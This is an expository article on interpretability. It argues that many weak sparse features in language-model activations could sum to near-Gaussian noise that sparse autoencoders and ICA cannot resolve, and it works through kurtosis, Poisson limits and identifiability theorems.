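# Weak sparse features as effective Gaussian noise in neural network activations

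## What does it mean to say that weak features look like Gaussian noise?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It holds a vector of d numbers for each token, and each layer computes a new version of that vector. The vector at one token position in one layer is called an *activation*. Later layers get information about the text only through these vectors, so researchers studying how a model arrives at its output put much of their effort into breaking activations into parts with a recognisable meaning.

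The usual tools for splitting an activation into meaningful parts recover much of it, but not all. The rest may be the sum of a huge number of meaningful parts, each so weak that together they resemble Gaussian noise, the least structured kind of randomness. The parts would be real, but we could learn almost nothing about what they are from the statistics of the activations. No single paper seems to set out this whole argument. Its pieces come from independent component analysis, an older branch of statistics, and from recent studies of where the current tools fall short.

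### Activations as sums of features

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the activation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of small networks trained on artificial data, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give examples such as a token referring to Martin Luther King or belonging to a clause that describes music. They also warn that "features are directions" is a claim about networks that could turn out to be false.

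A small example shows the idea. Suppose a layer has only d = 4 numbers and eight features. Four features point along the axes: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The other four have directions such as (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½), chosen so that they are at right angles to one another. At some token three features are active:

- "the text is in French", with value 4 and direction (½, ½, ½, ½)
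- "this is inside a quotation", with value 2 and direction (½, ½, −½, −½)
- "this token is a surname", with value 1 and direction (1, 0, 0, 0)

The activation is the sum, 4·(½, ½, ½, ½) + 2·(½, ½, −½, −½) + 1·(1, 0, 0, 0) = (4, 3, 1, 1).

An observer has only the vector (4, 3, 1, 1). The simplest way to read a feature back is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. This gives 4.5 for French and 2.5 for the quotation, both near the true values. For the surname, the smallest feature, it gives 4, of which 1 comes from the feature itself and 3 from the other two.

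*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are only nearly orthogonal. The overlaps in the example are large because it has only four dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a real layer could hold very many features with small overlaps. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the dot-product reading of a feature into a signal, the *cross-talk* from other active features, and a residual for anything that features do not describe. In the surname's reading, the signal is 1, the cross-talk is 3 and the residual is 0.

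Superposition works only if most features are off most of the time. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, the cross-talk on the other two is negative, and a decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

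Elhage and colleagues remark that a language model might benefit from representing each person ever mentioned in writing, and in a footnote they often imagine "an infinite number of features with importance asymptotically approaching zero". By importance they mean weight in the training loss, which need not match size in the activation. Still, a long list of features with no natural end could be the source of the weak features.

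Researchers usually look for features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained on a model's activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) approximates each activation as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. The encoder computes the weights by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. The decoder then computes the weighted sum. Training lowers the squared reconstruction error together with a penalty on the size of the weights, and the penalty keeps most weights at zero. Because they expected superposition, Bricken and colleagues made most of their dictionaries larger than the layer, with up to 131,072 directions for 512 neurons. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*, and it may or may not match a feature that the model has.

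The *SAE residual* is the activation minus the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This residual can be substantial. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with 64 active latents failed to explain 12–33% of the variance outside the single direction of largest variance.

### The model x = Σ s_i w_i

The whole argument rests on one equation,

x = Σ s_i w_i,

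where x is the activation, w_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, and s_i is its value at the token in question. Statisticians call s_i a *source*. It is zero except with probability p_i, the feature's *firing rate*. The sum of all the firing rates, λ, is the number of features active at a typical token. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, for instance, each source is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. It is simplest to begin with sources that are independent of one another. Features of real text are surely not (French and French surnames go together), and this is one of the places where the argument may break.

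Now split the sum in two:

x = (sum over strong features) + (sum over weak features).

The second sum is the *tail*. The equation doesn't specify which features are strong and which are weak. If "weak" meant "whatever the autoencoder missed", the claim that autoencoders miss weak features would be true by definition. The definition of "weak" given below therefore refers only to the activations.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use a similar split in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They write an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, which they say might be Gaussian noise, features that are not directions, or something else. Their equation for the SAE residual has three terms: the dense part, the errors that the autoencoder introduces, and the features it has not learned. In these terms, the hypothesis about weak features is that a large enough collection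 of unlearned features could look like dense Gaussian noise, so an observer would have trouble telling the unlearned features from the dense part.

"Noise" describes how the tail of weak features looks to an outside observer. Nothing in the model needs to be random. The same text produces the same activation every time, and later layers may well use a feature that the observer cannot pick out.

### Gaussians and departures from them

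A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve. Its mean and variance determine it completely, and extreme values are rare, with fewer than one draw in a million falling more than five standard deviations from the mean. In many dimensions, a distribution is Gaussian if its projection onto every line is a bell curve. Its mean and covariances (how each pair of coordinates varies together) then determine it completely.

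According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities is close to Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions, as long as no small group of them dominates the total. Elhage and colleagues apply this to superposition in another footnote, where they write that sparse variables are very non-Gaussian but the superposition of many of them "will gradually look more Gaussian". They were discussing image-generating networks, whose designers often assume Gaussian internal variables, and did not extend the remark to language models.

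*Skewness* and *excess kurtosis* are two common measures of how far a quantity departs from a Gaussian. Both are computed after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Skewness is the average cube of the result. It is zero for any symmetric distribution and positive when the large deviations are mostly upward, as they are for a feature that is usually off and occasionally on. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3, so that a Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of zero.

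Sparse sources can have very large excess kurtosis. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives the example of a source that is nonzero with probability p, when it takes one of two opposite values with equal chance. Its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3. If the source is nonzero on one token in a hundred, its excess kurtosis is 97, and each nonzero value is ten standard deviations from zero, a distance a Gaussian variable almost never reaches. At p = 1/3 the excess kurtosis is exactly zero, even though a variable with only three possible values is clearly not Gaussian. Zero excess kurtosis is therefore not enough to show that a variable is Gaussian, although a high value does rule it out.

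### The argument in four steps

1. An activation contains many weak features.
2. By the central limit theorem, their sum is nearly Gaussian.
3. A Gaussian has no preferred directions. After a rescaling that gives it the same variance every way, it looks the same from every angle, and the feature directions w_i leave no mark on it.
4. Methods that find features through non-Gaussian structure therefore miss the weak ones, which remain behind as an unexplained remainder.

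A two-dimensional example illustrates the claim about directions. If two sparse sources lie at right angles, usually at most one is active in a given sample, so most points fall along two crossing lines, which are the feature directions. If both sources are instead Gaussian with equal variance, the points form a round blob, and any other pair of perpendicular axes would produce the same blob. A Gaussian with unequal variances has a long axis and a short one, but these only reflect how much the data varies in each direction. When hundreds of features contribute to each axis, the axis need not line up with any of them.

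These methods all rely on those crossing lines in some way. *Independent component analysis* (ICA), which recovers independent sources from their linear mixtures, does so explicitly. Forré explains that, because of the central limit theorem, a mixture tends to look more Gaussian than its sources, so the least Gaussian directions are the best candidates for the sources. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) apply ICA to language models, reasoning that a meaningful direction should respond to only a few tokens and should therefore look less Gaussian than a random direction. They centre the activations, equalise the variances and then search for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. Sparse autoencoders are instead trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few latents, but sparse distributions are also non-Gaussian. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation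 Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that for independent sources that are only sometimes on, sparse dictionary learning and ICA correspond so closely that algorithms for one can solve the other.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Models may not have many weak features beyond those that dictionaries already contain. Or they may have them, but with too few active at once, or too much dependence between them, for their sum to be approximately Gaussian. It is a theorem that a Gaussian has no preferred directions, but the theorem applies strictly only to exact Gaussians, and Forré proves a classical result of Cramér's that a finite sum of independent non-Gaussian sources is never exactly Gaussian. Some trace of the features always remains, so how well they are hidden depends on how much data it would take to detect that trace. Finally, these methods might miss the weak features while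 most of the SAE residual comes from something else, such as the autoencoder's own errors. The following sections therefore test the steps in turn.

### Weak features and rare features

"Weak" and "rare" describe different properties of a feature, though writers on this subject often conflate them. A feature is *rare* if its firing rate p is small. It is *weak* if its *amplitude ratio* t is small. This ratio is the feature's size when active divided by the standard deviation of everything else along its direction. In Shi and colleagues' terms, t is the size of the signal relative to the typical variation of the cross-talk and residual combined.

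A feature can be rare without being weak. Suppose feature A fires on one token in a million, with t = 20, and feature B fires on three tokens in ten, with t = 0.2. A is easy to detect when it fires, and the only difficulty is collecting enough text to catch it a few times. B can't be detected from any single token, only as a slight shift across a great many tokens. Yet B accounts for about twenty times as much of the variance as A.

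The phrase *dark matter* has more than one meaning in the literature. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah uses it for features too rare for present dictionaries to resolve. Engels and colleagues use it for the unexplained variance. Feature A could be dark matter in Olah's sense and add almost nothing to the unexplained variance, while many features like B could make up much of that variance without any of them being rare.

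Rarity alone does not make sources look Gaussian. The rarer a source is, the less Gaussian it is on its own, as the formula 1/p − 3 shows. The sum of many sources can look Gaussian when many of them are active at the same token. If a million features each fire at one token in ten thousand, then λ = 100, so about a hundred contributions add up at every token and their sum could plausibly follow a bell curve. If each fires at one token in ten million, then λ = 0.1, and the tail is far from Gaussian because it is empty at about nine tokens out of ten and consists of isolated spikes at the rest.

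## When do many rare features add up to a Gaussian?

Excess kurtosis shows where, between λ = 0.1 and λ = 100, a sum of features starts to look Gaussian. The simplest case ignores geometry and assumes that the weak features are independent, have the same size when active, and all push the reading in the same direction. Real features break each of these assumptions, but the effect of dropping one is easy to work out once the simple case is clear.

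### The 1/λ rule

Take one feature that has value a with probability p and is otherwise zero. If p is small, the mean pa is tiny compared with a, and subtracting it hardly changes anything. The variance is then about pa² and the average fourth power about pa⁴. Dividing the fourth power by the squared variance gives

excess kurtosis of one feature ≈ 1/p.

The exact excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is 995 for a feature that fires on one token in a thousand. The size a cancels, so on its own, a feature with small values is as far from Gaussian as one with large values.

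Adding features together calls for a quantity that adds. Fourth powers don't, because (x + y)⁴ contains cross terms. The *fourth cumulant* does. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, minus three times the squared variance, and dividing it by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis. Forré proves that the fourth cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their fourth cumulants, just as with variances. For n equal features the fourth cumulant is therefore about npa⁴ and the variance about npa², so

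excess kurtosis of the sum ≈ npa⁴ / (npa²)² = 1/(np) = 1/λ.

If a tail has n = 10,000 features and each fires with probability p = 0.001, then λ = np = 10 and the excess kurtosis is about 0.1. Between 5 and 15 features are active on about 90% of tokens, and only one token in 22,000 has no active features. If p is instead 0.00001, then λ = 0.1 and the excess kurtosis is about 10. In that case, 90% of tokens have no active features, and a single firing puts the total almost three standard deviations above its mean.

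Both tails contain the same number of features, and they differ only in how many are active at once.

Skewness falls more slowly than excess kurtosis as λ grows. The third cumulant of the sum is about npa³, and dividing it by the variance to the power 3/2 gives a skewness of 1/√λ. At λ = 100, the excess kurtosis is 0.01 but the skewness is still 0.1. If half the features raise the reading and half lower it, the skewness cancels but the excess kurtosis stays the same.

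All the higher cumulants of these sums shrink together as λ grows. This matters because a variable can have zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian, so a small value of 1/λ would not be enough by itself. In physics, the same mathematics describes *shot noise*, a signal made of pulses that arrive at random times. The counterpart of λ is the overlap γ, the average pulse length divided by the average wait between pulses. A formula in Theodorsen (2019), *Scaling of shot noise processes*, implies that every cumulant of the signal is proportional to γ. Rescaling the signal to unit variance then makes the cumulant of order m proportional to γ^(1 − m/2), which falls towards zero as γ grows for every order above two. According to *Auto-correlation function and frequency spectrum* (2017), the limit is Gaussian whatever the shape of the pulses and the distribution of their sizes. When γ is small,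 the signal spends long periods close to zero, as *Level crossings and excess times* (2017) describes.

### Features of unequal size

Multiplying a quantity by w multiplies its fourth cumulant by w⁴ and its variance by w². If feature i supplies a share v_i of the total variance and has excess kurtosis k_i, then

excess kurtosis of the sum = Σ v_i² k_i.

*Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (2018) uses the two-term version for the sum of a Gaussian and a uniform variable. Because the variance shares are squared, many small features together add little excess kurtosis, while a single large one can add a lot. A feature that fires on one token in a hundred and supplies 30% of the variance adds about 0.3² × 100 = 9 to the excess kurtosis, even if everything else is Gaussian.

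For rare on/off features with sizes a_i, the formula becomes Σ p_i a_i⁴ / (Σ p_i a_i²)². Its reciprocal is an effective number of active features, which is at most λ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose ten features of size 1 are active at a typical token, and one further feature of size 10 fires on 1% of tokens. The large feature reduces the effective number from 10 to (10 + 1)² / (10 + 100) = 1.1, which removes most of the effect of averaging over many features.

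A feature's size can also vary from one firing to the next. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) writes a sparse variable as the product of an on/off switch and an independent amplitude A. The excess kurtosis of a sum of rare variables of this kind is 1/λ times E[A⁴]/E[A²]², where E means the average over firings. This ratio is 1 if the amplitude never varies and 1.8 if it is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a framework for testing sparse autoencoders on artificial data, draws amplitudes from a Gaussian and sets negative values to zero. If the Gaussian is centred at zero, the ratio is 3, so three times as many features must be active to reach the same excess kurtosis as with a fixed amplitude.

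### How close to Gaussian, and how fast

The central limit theorem requires that no small group of terms dominates the total, a condition that is easy to misread when features are rare. In the example with p = 0.00001, each of the 10,000 features contributes only one ten-thousandth of the variance, so none dominates on average. But when any features in the tail are active, usually only one is, and it makes up the tail's entire sum.

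The *Lindeberg condition* makes the requirement precise. For any threshold set at a fixed fraction of the total's standard deviation, such as a tenth, contributions above the threshold must account for a vanishing share of the variance as the sum grows. Here the total has standard deviation a√λ, so each firing measures 1/√λ standard deviations. If λ grows, the firings eventually fall below any threshold and the condition holds. If λ stays fixed, the firings keep their size relative to the total and continue to supply all of the variance, so the condition fails however many features there are.

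The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the remaining error. For n identical terms the error falls as 1/√n, but the bound also depends on how lopsided each term is, and for rare features this changes the rate to 1/√(np), or 1/√λ. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) reviews results that cover unequal firing rates. For any k, the probability that at most k features are active differs from the Gaussian value by no more than 0.7915/σ, where σ² is the variance of the number of active features. When all the features are rare, σ² is close to λ, so the bound is about 0.08 for λ = 100 and 0.25 for λ = 10. For λ = 0.1 the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

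The bound covers the worst case, but the error for a count does shrink at the bound's rate. A count takes only whole values, so its cumulative distribution rises in jumps. When λ = 10, the most common count has a probability of about one in eight, and a smooth curve must be off by at least half that amount at the corresponding jump. Features of many different sizes would blur these jumps, but any skewness would still shrink only as 1/√λ. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many active features.

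### The compound Poisson limit

If the features become more numerous and rarer while λ stays constant, the number active at a token approaches a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. Lucien Le Cam proved in 1960 that for any event, the probabilities under the true distribution and the Poisson one differ by at most Σ p_i². *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives a short proof, which pairs each on/off variable with a Poisson variable of the same mean so that the two differ with probability at most p_i². For 10,000 features, the bound is 0.01 when p = 0.001 and one in a million when p = 0.00001. The Poisson approximation is accurate in both cases, and a Poisson distribution with a large λ is itself nearly Gaussian.

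The *compound Poisson* distribution also accounts for the amplitudes. It is the distribution of a sum in which the number of terms is Poisson and the terms are independent draws from one distribution. *Compound Poisson Approximation via Information Functionals* (Barbour, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) bounds the error of this approximation for whole-number amplitudes, using relative entropy, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. When all features fire at the same rate p, the relative entropy is at most about p². The argument is that the true sum and its approximation draw amplitudes from the same distribution and differ only in the number of terms, so the amplitudes add no further error.

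When at least one weak feature is active in a compound Poisson tail with λ = 0.1, exactly one is active 95% of the time. If these firings stand out from the rest of the activation, they are close to ideal data for finding feature directions. A dictionary might still miss such features because it has too few entries or because the training text contains too few examples, but their resemblance to Gaussian noise could not be the reason.

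### Bell curves along random directions

An activation's projection onto a direction u is Σ s_i (u·w_i). A second kind of averaging arises when u is chosen at random in a high-dimensional space. Such a u has a small overlap with nearly every other direction, which can produce a bell curve even when only one feature is active at a time.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman described this effect in 1984. According to the summary in *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Meckes, 2008), most one-dimensional projections of a large collection of high-dimensional vectors are close to Gaussian "regardless of the structure of the data", provided the vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly orthogonal to one another.

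*A Concentration Theorem for Projections* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma, 2012) gives a striking example, in which the data points are the corners of a simplex, the high-dimensional version of a triangle. This is essentially a layer with 1,000 perpendicular features, where each token activates exactly one feature, always with the same size. A random direction has 1,000 different overlaps with these features, and the overlaps behave like 1,000 draws from a Gaussian. The reading at each token is one of these overlaps, so a histogram over many tokens forms a bell curve. Along one of the feature directions, however, the reading is the same at 999 tokens out of 1,000 and jumps at the other.

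Projecting a fixed vector x onto a random direction in d dimensions gives a nearly Gaussian value with variance V = ‖x‖²/d. Because V varies from token to token, the projections across tokens follow a mixture of Gaussians. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, prove that the projections converge to such a mixture exactly when, as the dimension grows, the distribution of V converges and independently drawn vectors become nearly orthogonal. One of their examples models rare features as independent coordinates that are each on with a small probability, so that an average of λ are on at a time. In suitable units, V is then a Poisson count with mean λ.

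The excess kurtosis follows in two steps. For a given V, the average square of the reading is V and the average fourth power is 3V². Averaging both over all tokens gives

excess kurtosis = 3E[V²]/E[V]² − 3 = 3Var(V)/E[V]².

A Poisson count has mean λ and variance λ, so the result is 3λ/λ² = 3/λ, which is 0.3 when λ = 10 and 30 when λ = 0.1. This is three times what the rule for equal weights gives, because a random direction overlaps more with some features than with others.

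In the simplex example, exactly one feature is active on every token, so V is constant and the excess kurtosis is close to zero. Independent features with λ = 1 would give 3. The excess kurtosis along a random direction therefore measures how much the vector's length varies between tokens. It indicates the number of active features only if those features are independent.

Bell-shaped histograms along random directions are therefore weak evidence that many features are active at once. Dümbgen and Zerial caution against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look normal. Trying more random directions doesn't help much. Meckes proves that the expected number of tries before a projection departs from a Gaussian by a given amount grows at least exponentially with the dimension, although the constants in the proof are very small. Independent component analysis avoids this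 problem because it doesn't pick its directions at random. Whether it can find a particular feature depends on that feature's strength along its own direction.

Calculations about superposition can easily confuse averaging over random feature directions with averaging over text. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) considers the cross-talk from s other active features with random directions and values no larger than 1. Each overlap has variance 1/d, so the cross-talk has variance at most s/d, and the paper approximates it by a Gaussian to estimate how often decoding succeeds. Part of the randomness in this calculation comes from drawing the directions. In a trained model, the directions stay the same from token to token, so the cross-talk on a given feature changes only because different features are active. It looks Gaussian over the text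 only if enough features are active at once.

### The tail of a power law

The number of active features that a dictionary leaves out depends on how quickly firing rates fall from common features to rare ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses a model in which all features have the same size and the i-th most common has a firing rate proportional to i^−(1+α). In this model, a sparse autoencoder with N latents does best by learning the N most common features. One simulation in the paper uses α = 0.5, so firing rates are proportional to i^−1.5.

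Take p_i = i^(−1.5) and remove the N most common features. The expected number active among the rest is

λ ≈ ∫ i^(−1.5) di from N to infinity = 2/√N.

Beyond rank 10,000, λ is 0.02, so the remainder is empty at 49 out of 50 tokens and has an excess kurtosis of about 50. With a dictionary of a million features, λ falls to 0.002 and the excess kurtosis rises to about 500. As the dictionary includes more of the common features, the remainder becomes spikier and less Gaussian.

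With an exponent of 1, however, the sum of 1/i from rank N to rank M is about ln(M/N), which grows without limit as M does, so the remainder's λ depends on where the list of features ends. In the table, p_i is i raised to minus the exponent, the list stops at a billion features, and the excess kurtosis is 1/λ.

| Exponent | λ beyond rank 10,000 | Excess kurtosis | λ beyond rank 1,000,000 | Excess kurtosis |
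|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 11.5 | 0.09 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 1,600 | 0.0006 | 1,500 | 0.0007 |

A larger constant in front of the power law can delay the effect. If p_i = 500·i^(−1.5), capped at 1, about 190 features are active at a typical token and λ beyond rank 10,000 is 10. With a small dictionary, the remainder would look fairly Gaussian. But λ still falls as 1/√N, to 1 beyond rank one million and 0.1 beyond rank one hundred million.

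Nobody has measured the exponent for real features, only for the latents of trained autoencoders, and those measurements disagree. Michaud and colleagues sorted latents by firing rate in two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, they found slopes of −0.74 with 16,000 latents and −0.57 with 32,000. They read these slopes as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so the slopes imply an exponent below 1, the case in which the remainder's λ hardly shrinks. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders on an early layer of a Gemma 2 model. They found exponents between 1.00 and 1.20 in the middle of the range, with a steeper drop among the rarest latents. Part of that drop may come from measuring the rates on only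 100,000 tokens, too few to catch most latents that fire less than once in 100,000.

Latents are also an imperfect guide to features. Michaud and colleagues point out that a latent can stand for a combination of features, or take over some of the firings that belong to a more general latent. The features in question have no latent, so their firing rates have to be extrapolated. *SynthSAEBench* uses a power law by default because concept frequencies in natural data follow one, but that reasoning doesn't determine the exponent accurately enough to choose between the rows of the table.

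The equal-size model also ignores which features a dictionary is likely to miss. A feature that fires with probability p and amplitude a contributes roughly pa² to the variance, so capturing one that fires often with a tiny amplitude does little to reduce an autoencoder's squared error. Peter and Søgaard found that when they kept only part of a dictionary, choosing latents by their mean squared activation gave better reconstructions than choosing the most frequently active ones. The features a dictionary misses could therefore include fairly common ones with small amplitudes. Ten thousand of these, each firing on one token in a hundred, give an average of λ = 100 active features per token and an excess kurtosis of 0.01. If the unexplained part of an activation is a sum of features that looks Gaussian, common but weak features are much better candidates than extremely rare ones.

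### Heavy-tailed amplitudes

The usual central limit theorem requires a finite variance. If the chance that an amplitude exceeds x falls as x^(−β), with β below 2, the variance is infinite and sums approach a *stable distribution* instead of a Gaussian. This distribution keeps the power-law tail, and the largest single term remains comparable to the whole sum however many terms there are.

Interference in wireless networks is a practical example of a sum of many terms that isn't Gaussian. A receiver picks up interference from a huge number of transmitters at random positions. *Modeling and Analysis of Cellular Networks using Stochastic Geometry* (ElSawy, Sultan-Salem and colleagues, 2016) explains that the nearest few dominate because of how signals weaken with distance. The total follows a stable distribution with much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

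Numbers in a computer are bounded, so the variance of an activation is always finite and a sum of enough independent features would look Gaussian. With heavy tails, the number of features needed can be very large. If an amplitude is usually 1 but reaches 30 on one firing in a thousand, the ratio E[A⁴]/E[A²]² is about 225. Bringing the excess kurtosis down to 0.1 then takes about 2,250 active features, compared with 10 if the amplitude were constant. A dictionary that captures the largest firings would help, much as a mobile network reduces interference by keeping the nearest transmitters off a user's frequency. ElSawy and colleagues note that the interference left under such protection no longer follows a stable distribution, but that it isn't Gaussian either.

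Kurtosis is also a poor guide when tails are heavy. With β between 2 and 4, the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite, so the sum approaches a Gaussian even though its excess kurtosis stays infinite however many features are added. An estimate from data would depend mostly on a few extreme values. Excess kurtosis can also be negative when tails are heavy. Forré mixes a flat distribution with a 0.1% share of a heavy-tailed one. The mixture's excess kurtosis is about −1, which would normally suggest lighter tails than a Gaussian's, but at a distance of 4 from the centre its density is about 310,000 times that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

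### Features that fire together

Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. A passage of French legal text activates many features for French and many for law, while a page of computer code activates others. Suppose that within each topic the weak features are independent and numerous enough for their sum to be nearly Gaussian. If topics differ in how many weak features they activate, or how strongly, the variance V of the sum differs between topics. Across all topics the sum is then a mixture of Gaussians with excess kurtosis 3Var(V)/E[V]², as it was along random directions.

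If V is 0.5 in half of the text and 1.5 in the other half, its mean is 1 and its variance 0.25, which makes the excess kurtosis 0.75. Adding more features doesn't reduce this number. Let λ_T be the expected number active in topic T, and λ the average of λ_T over the text. For features of equal size, the excess kurtosis along a random direction is

3/λ + 3Var(λ_T)/λ².

With 500 features active in half of the text and 1,500 in the other half, the first term is 0.003 and the second is 0.75. Nearly all of the departure from a Gaussian therefore comes from the difference between topics, and someone who only counted active features would expect an almost perfect Gaussian.

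The formula assumes that topics change the spread of the readings but not their centre. If a topic's features tend to push the reading the same way, each topic has its own centre. Dasgupta and colleagues show that two well-separated clusters usually stay apart under a random projection, so the result has two humps and no mixture of Gaussians with a common centre can describe it. The formula fit better within one cluster. When they projected the word counts of Reuters news articles about Canada onto random planes, most of the projections looked like mixtures of Gaussians with a common centre.

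Such departures carry information about topics but not necessarily about individual features, because the sum within each topic can still be almost exactly Gaussian. An observer could learn from the statistics that a passage is in French or about law without getting any closer to separating the hundreds of weak features active in it.

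## Why can ICA and sparse coding not split a Gaussian into features?

If the tail of weak features were exactly Gaussian, an observer with unlimited text could measure its covariance perfectly and still couldn't tell which features had produced the tail.

### Rotating the sources

Write the tail as x = Ws. The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, scaled so that every source in the list s has variance 1. If the sources are independent Gaussians, the density of s is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the length of s. A rotation Q leaves lengths unchanged, so Qs has the same distribution as s and is also a list of independent Gaussian sources. But

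x = Ws = (WQᵀ)(Qs),

so the features in the columns of WQᵀ account for the data exactly as well as those in W. Both sets give the same covariance, WWᵀ, and the covariance of a centred Gaussian determines everything else about it. For this reason Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, a standard tutorial, require the sources to be non-Gaussian.

With d features in d dimensions, W has d² entries. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it supplies only d(d + 1)/2 numbers, and the remaining d(d − 1)/2, which describe the rotation, are undetermined. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, about 8.4 million of W's 16.8 million degrees of freedom are undetermined, however much text the observer collects.

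ICA algorithms usually begin by *whitening* the data, which means transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Rotating whitened data gives whitened data again, so whitening doesn't determine which rotation to use. Hyvärinen (2013) points out in *Independent component analysis* that whitened Gaussian data contain nothing more for ICA to use, because uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are already independent. Uncorrelated coordinates of non-Gaussian data can still depend on each other, and ICA finds its rotation by removing that dependence.

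### Two Gaussian sources and two sparse ones

In a simple example, two independent sources lie along the axes of a plane. In the sparse version, each source is zero on 90% of tokens and otherwise equally likely to be 3.16 or −3.16. In the Gaussian version, each source follows a standard normal distribution. The sources have variance 1 in both versions.

The reading along a line at angle θ to the first axis is cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂. Its variance is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle in both versions, so we can't find the axes from the variance. In the sparse version, each source has an excess kurtosis of 7 and the reading has an excess kurtosis of 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), so the reading's kurtosis depends on the angle, as does its average absolute value.

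| Angle | Excess kurtosis, sparse | Average absolute value, sparse | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian | Average absolute value, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7.0 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.798 |
| 30° | 4.4 | 0.416 | 0 | 0.798 |
| 45° | 3.5 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.798 |

With the sparse data, we can find a feature direction by rotating the line until the excess kurtosis is highest or the average absolute value is smallest. With the Gaussian data, both measures are the same at every angle, so neither can pick out a direction.

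The same difference shows up as dependence between readings. At 45° the two perpendicular readings are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which are uncorrelated in both versions. In the sparse version, the two readings have the same absolute value whenever exactly one source is active, so each predicts the size of the other. In the Gaussian version they are independent, so they give no evidence that 45° is the wrong angle.

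### As many sources as dimensions

Pierre Comon proved the classical theorem of ICA in 1994. Suppose x = As, where A is an invertible square matrix and the sources are independent and not constant. Then the distribution of x determines the columns of A, up to order and scale, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

Suppose another set of independent sources r gives the same data as s. Then r has the same distribution as Cs for some invertible matrix C. If C only reorders and rescales the sources, the two sets are the same for practical purposes. Otherwise, at least one source contributes to two different entries of Cs. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. The entries of Cs are independent, so the shared source must be Gaussian. *Identifiability of overcomplete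 independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) traces Comon's result to this theorem.

The simplest case shows where non-Gaussianity enters. Let ψ₁(u) be the logarithm of the average of exp(ius₁), and define ψ₂ in the same way. These functions add when independent variables add, and their Taylor coefficients are the cumulants, up to constant factors. If s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ are independent, then

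ψ₁(u + v) + ψ₂(u − v) = f(u) + g(v)

for some functions f and g. Differentiating once with respect to u and once with respect to v removes the right-hand side and leaves

ψ₁″(u + v) = ψ₂″(u − v).

The quantities u + v and u − v can vary independently, so both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Then ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic, and only Gaussians have quadratic ψ. Any skewness or excess kurtosis would add a cubic or quartic term, and the equation would no longer hold.

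ICA can still separate the sources if only one is Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source contributes to only one entry of Cs, so one entry contains only the Gaussian source. If the Gaussian source also contributed to another entry, the two entries would be correlated. With two Gaussian sources, the rotation argument applies within the plane they span.

### More features than dimensions

Comon's theorem doesn't cover superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. Wang and Seigal give the conditions under which the distribution of x determines the feature directions in this *overcomplete* case, again assuming independent, non-constant sources. The alternatives they consider have no more sources than the original model and the same number of Gaussian sources.

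- With no Gaussian source, it does if and only if no two directions are parallel.
- With one Gaussian source, a sufficient and necessary condition for directions a₁, a₂, … with no two parallel is that no weighted sum of the matrices a_j a_jᵀ equals bbᵀ for some new direction b. The weights may be negative.
- With two or more Gaussian sources, it never does.

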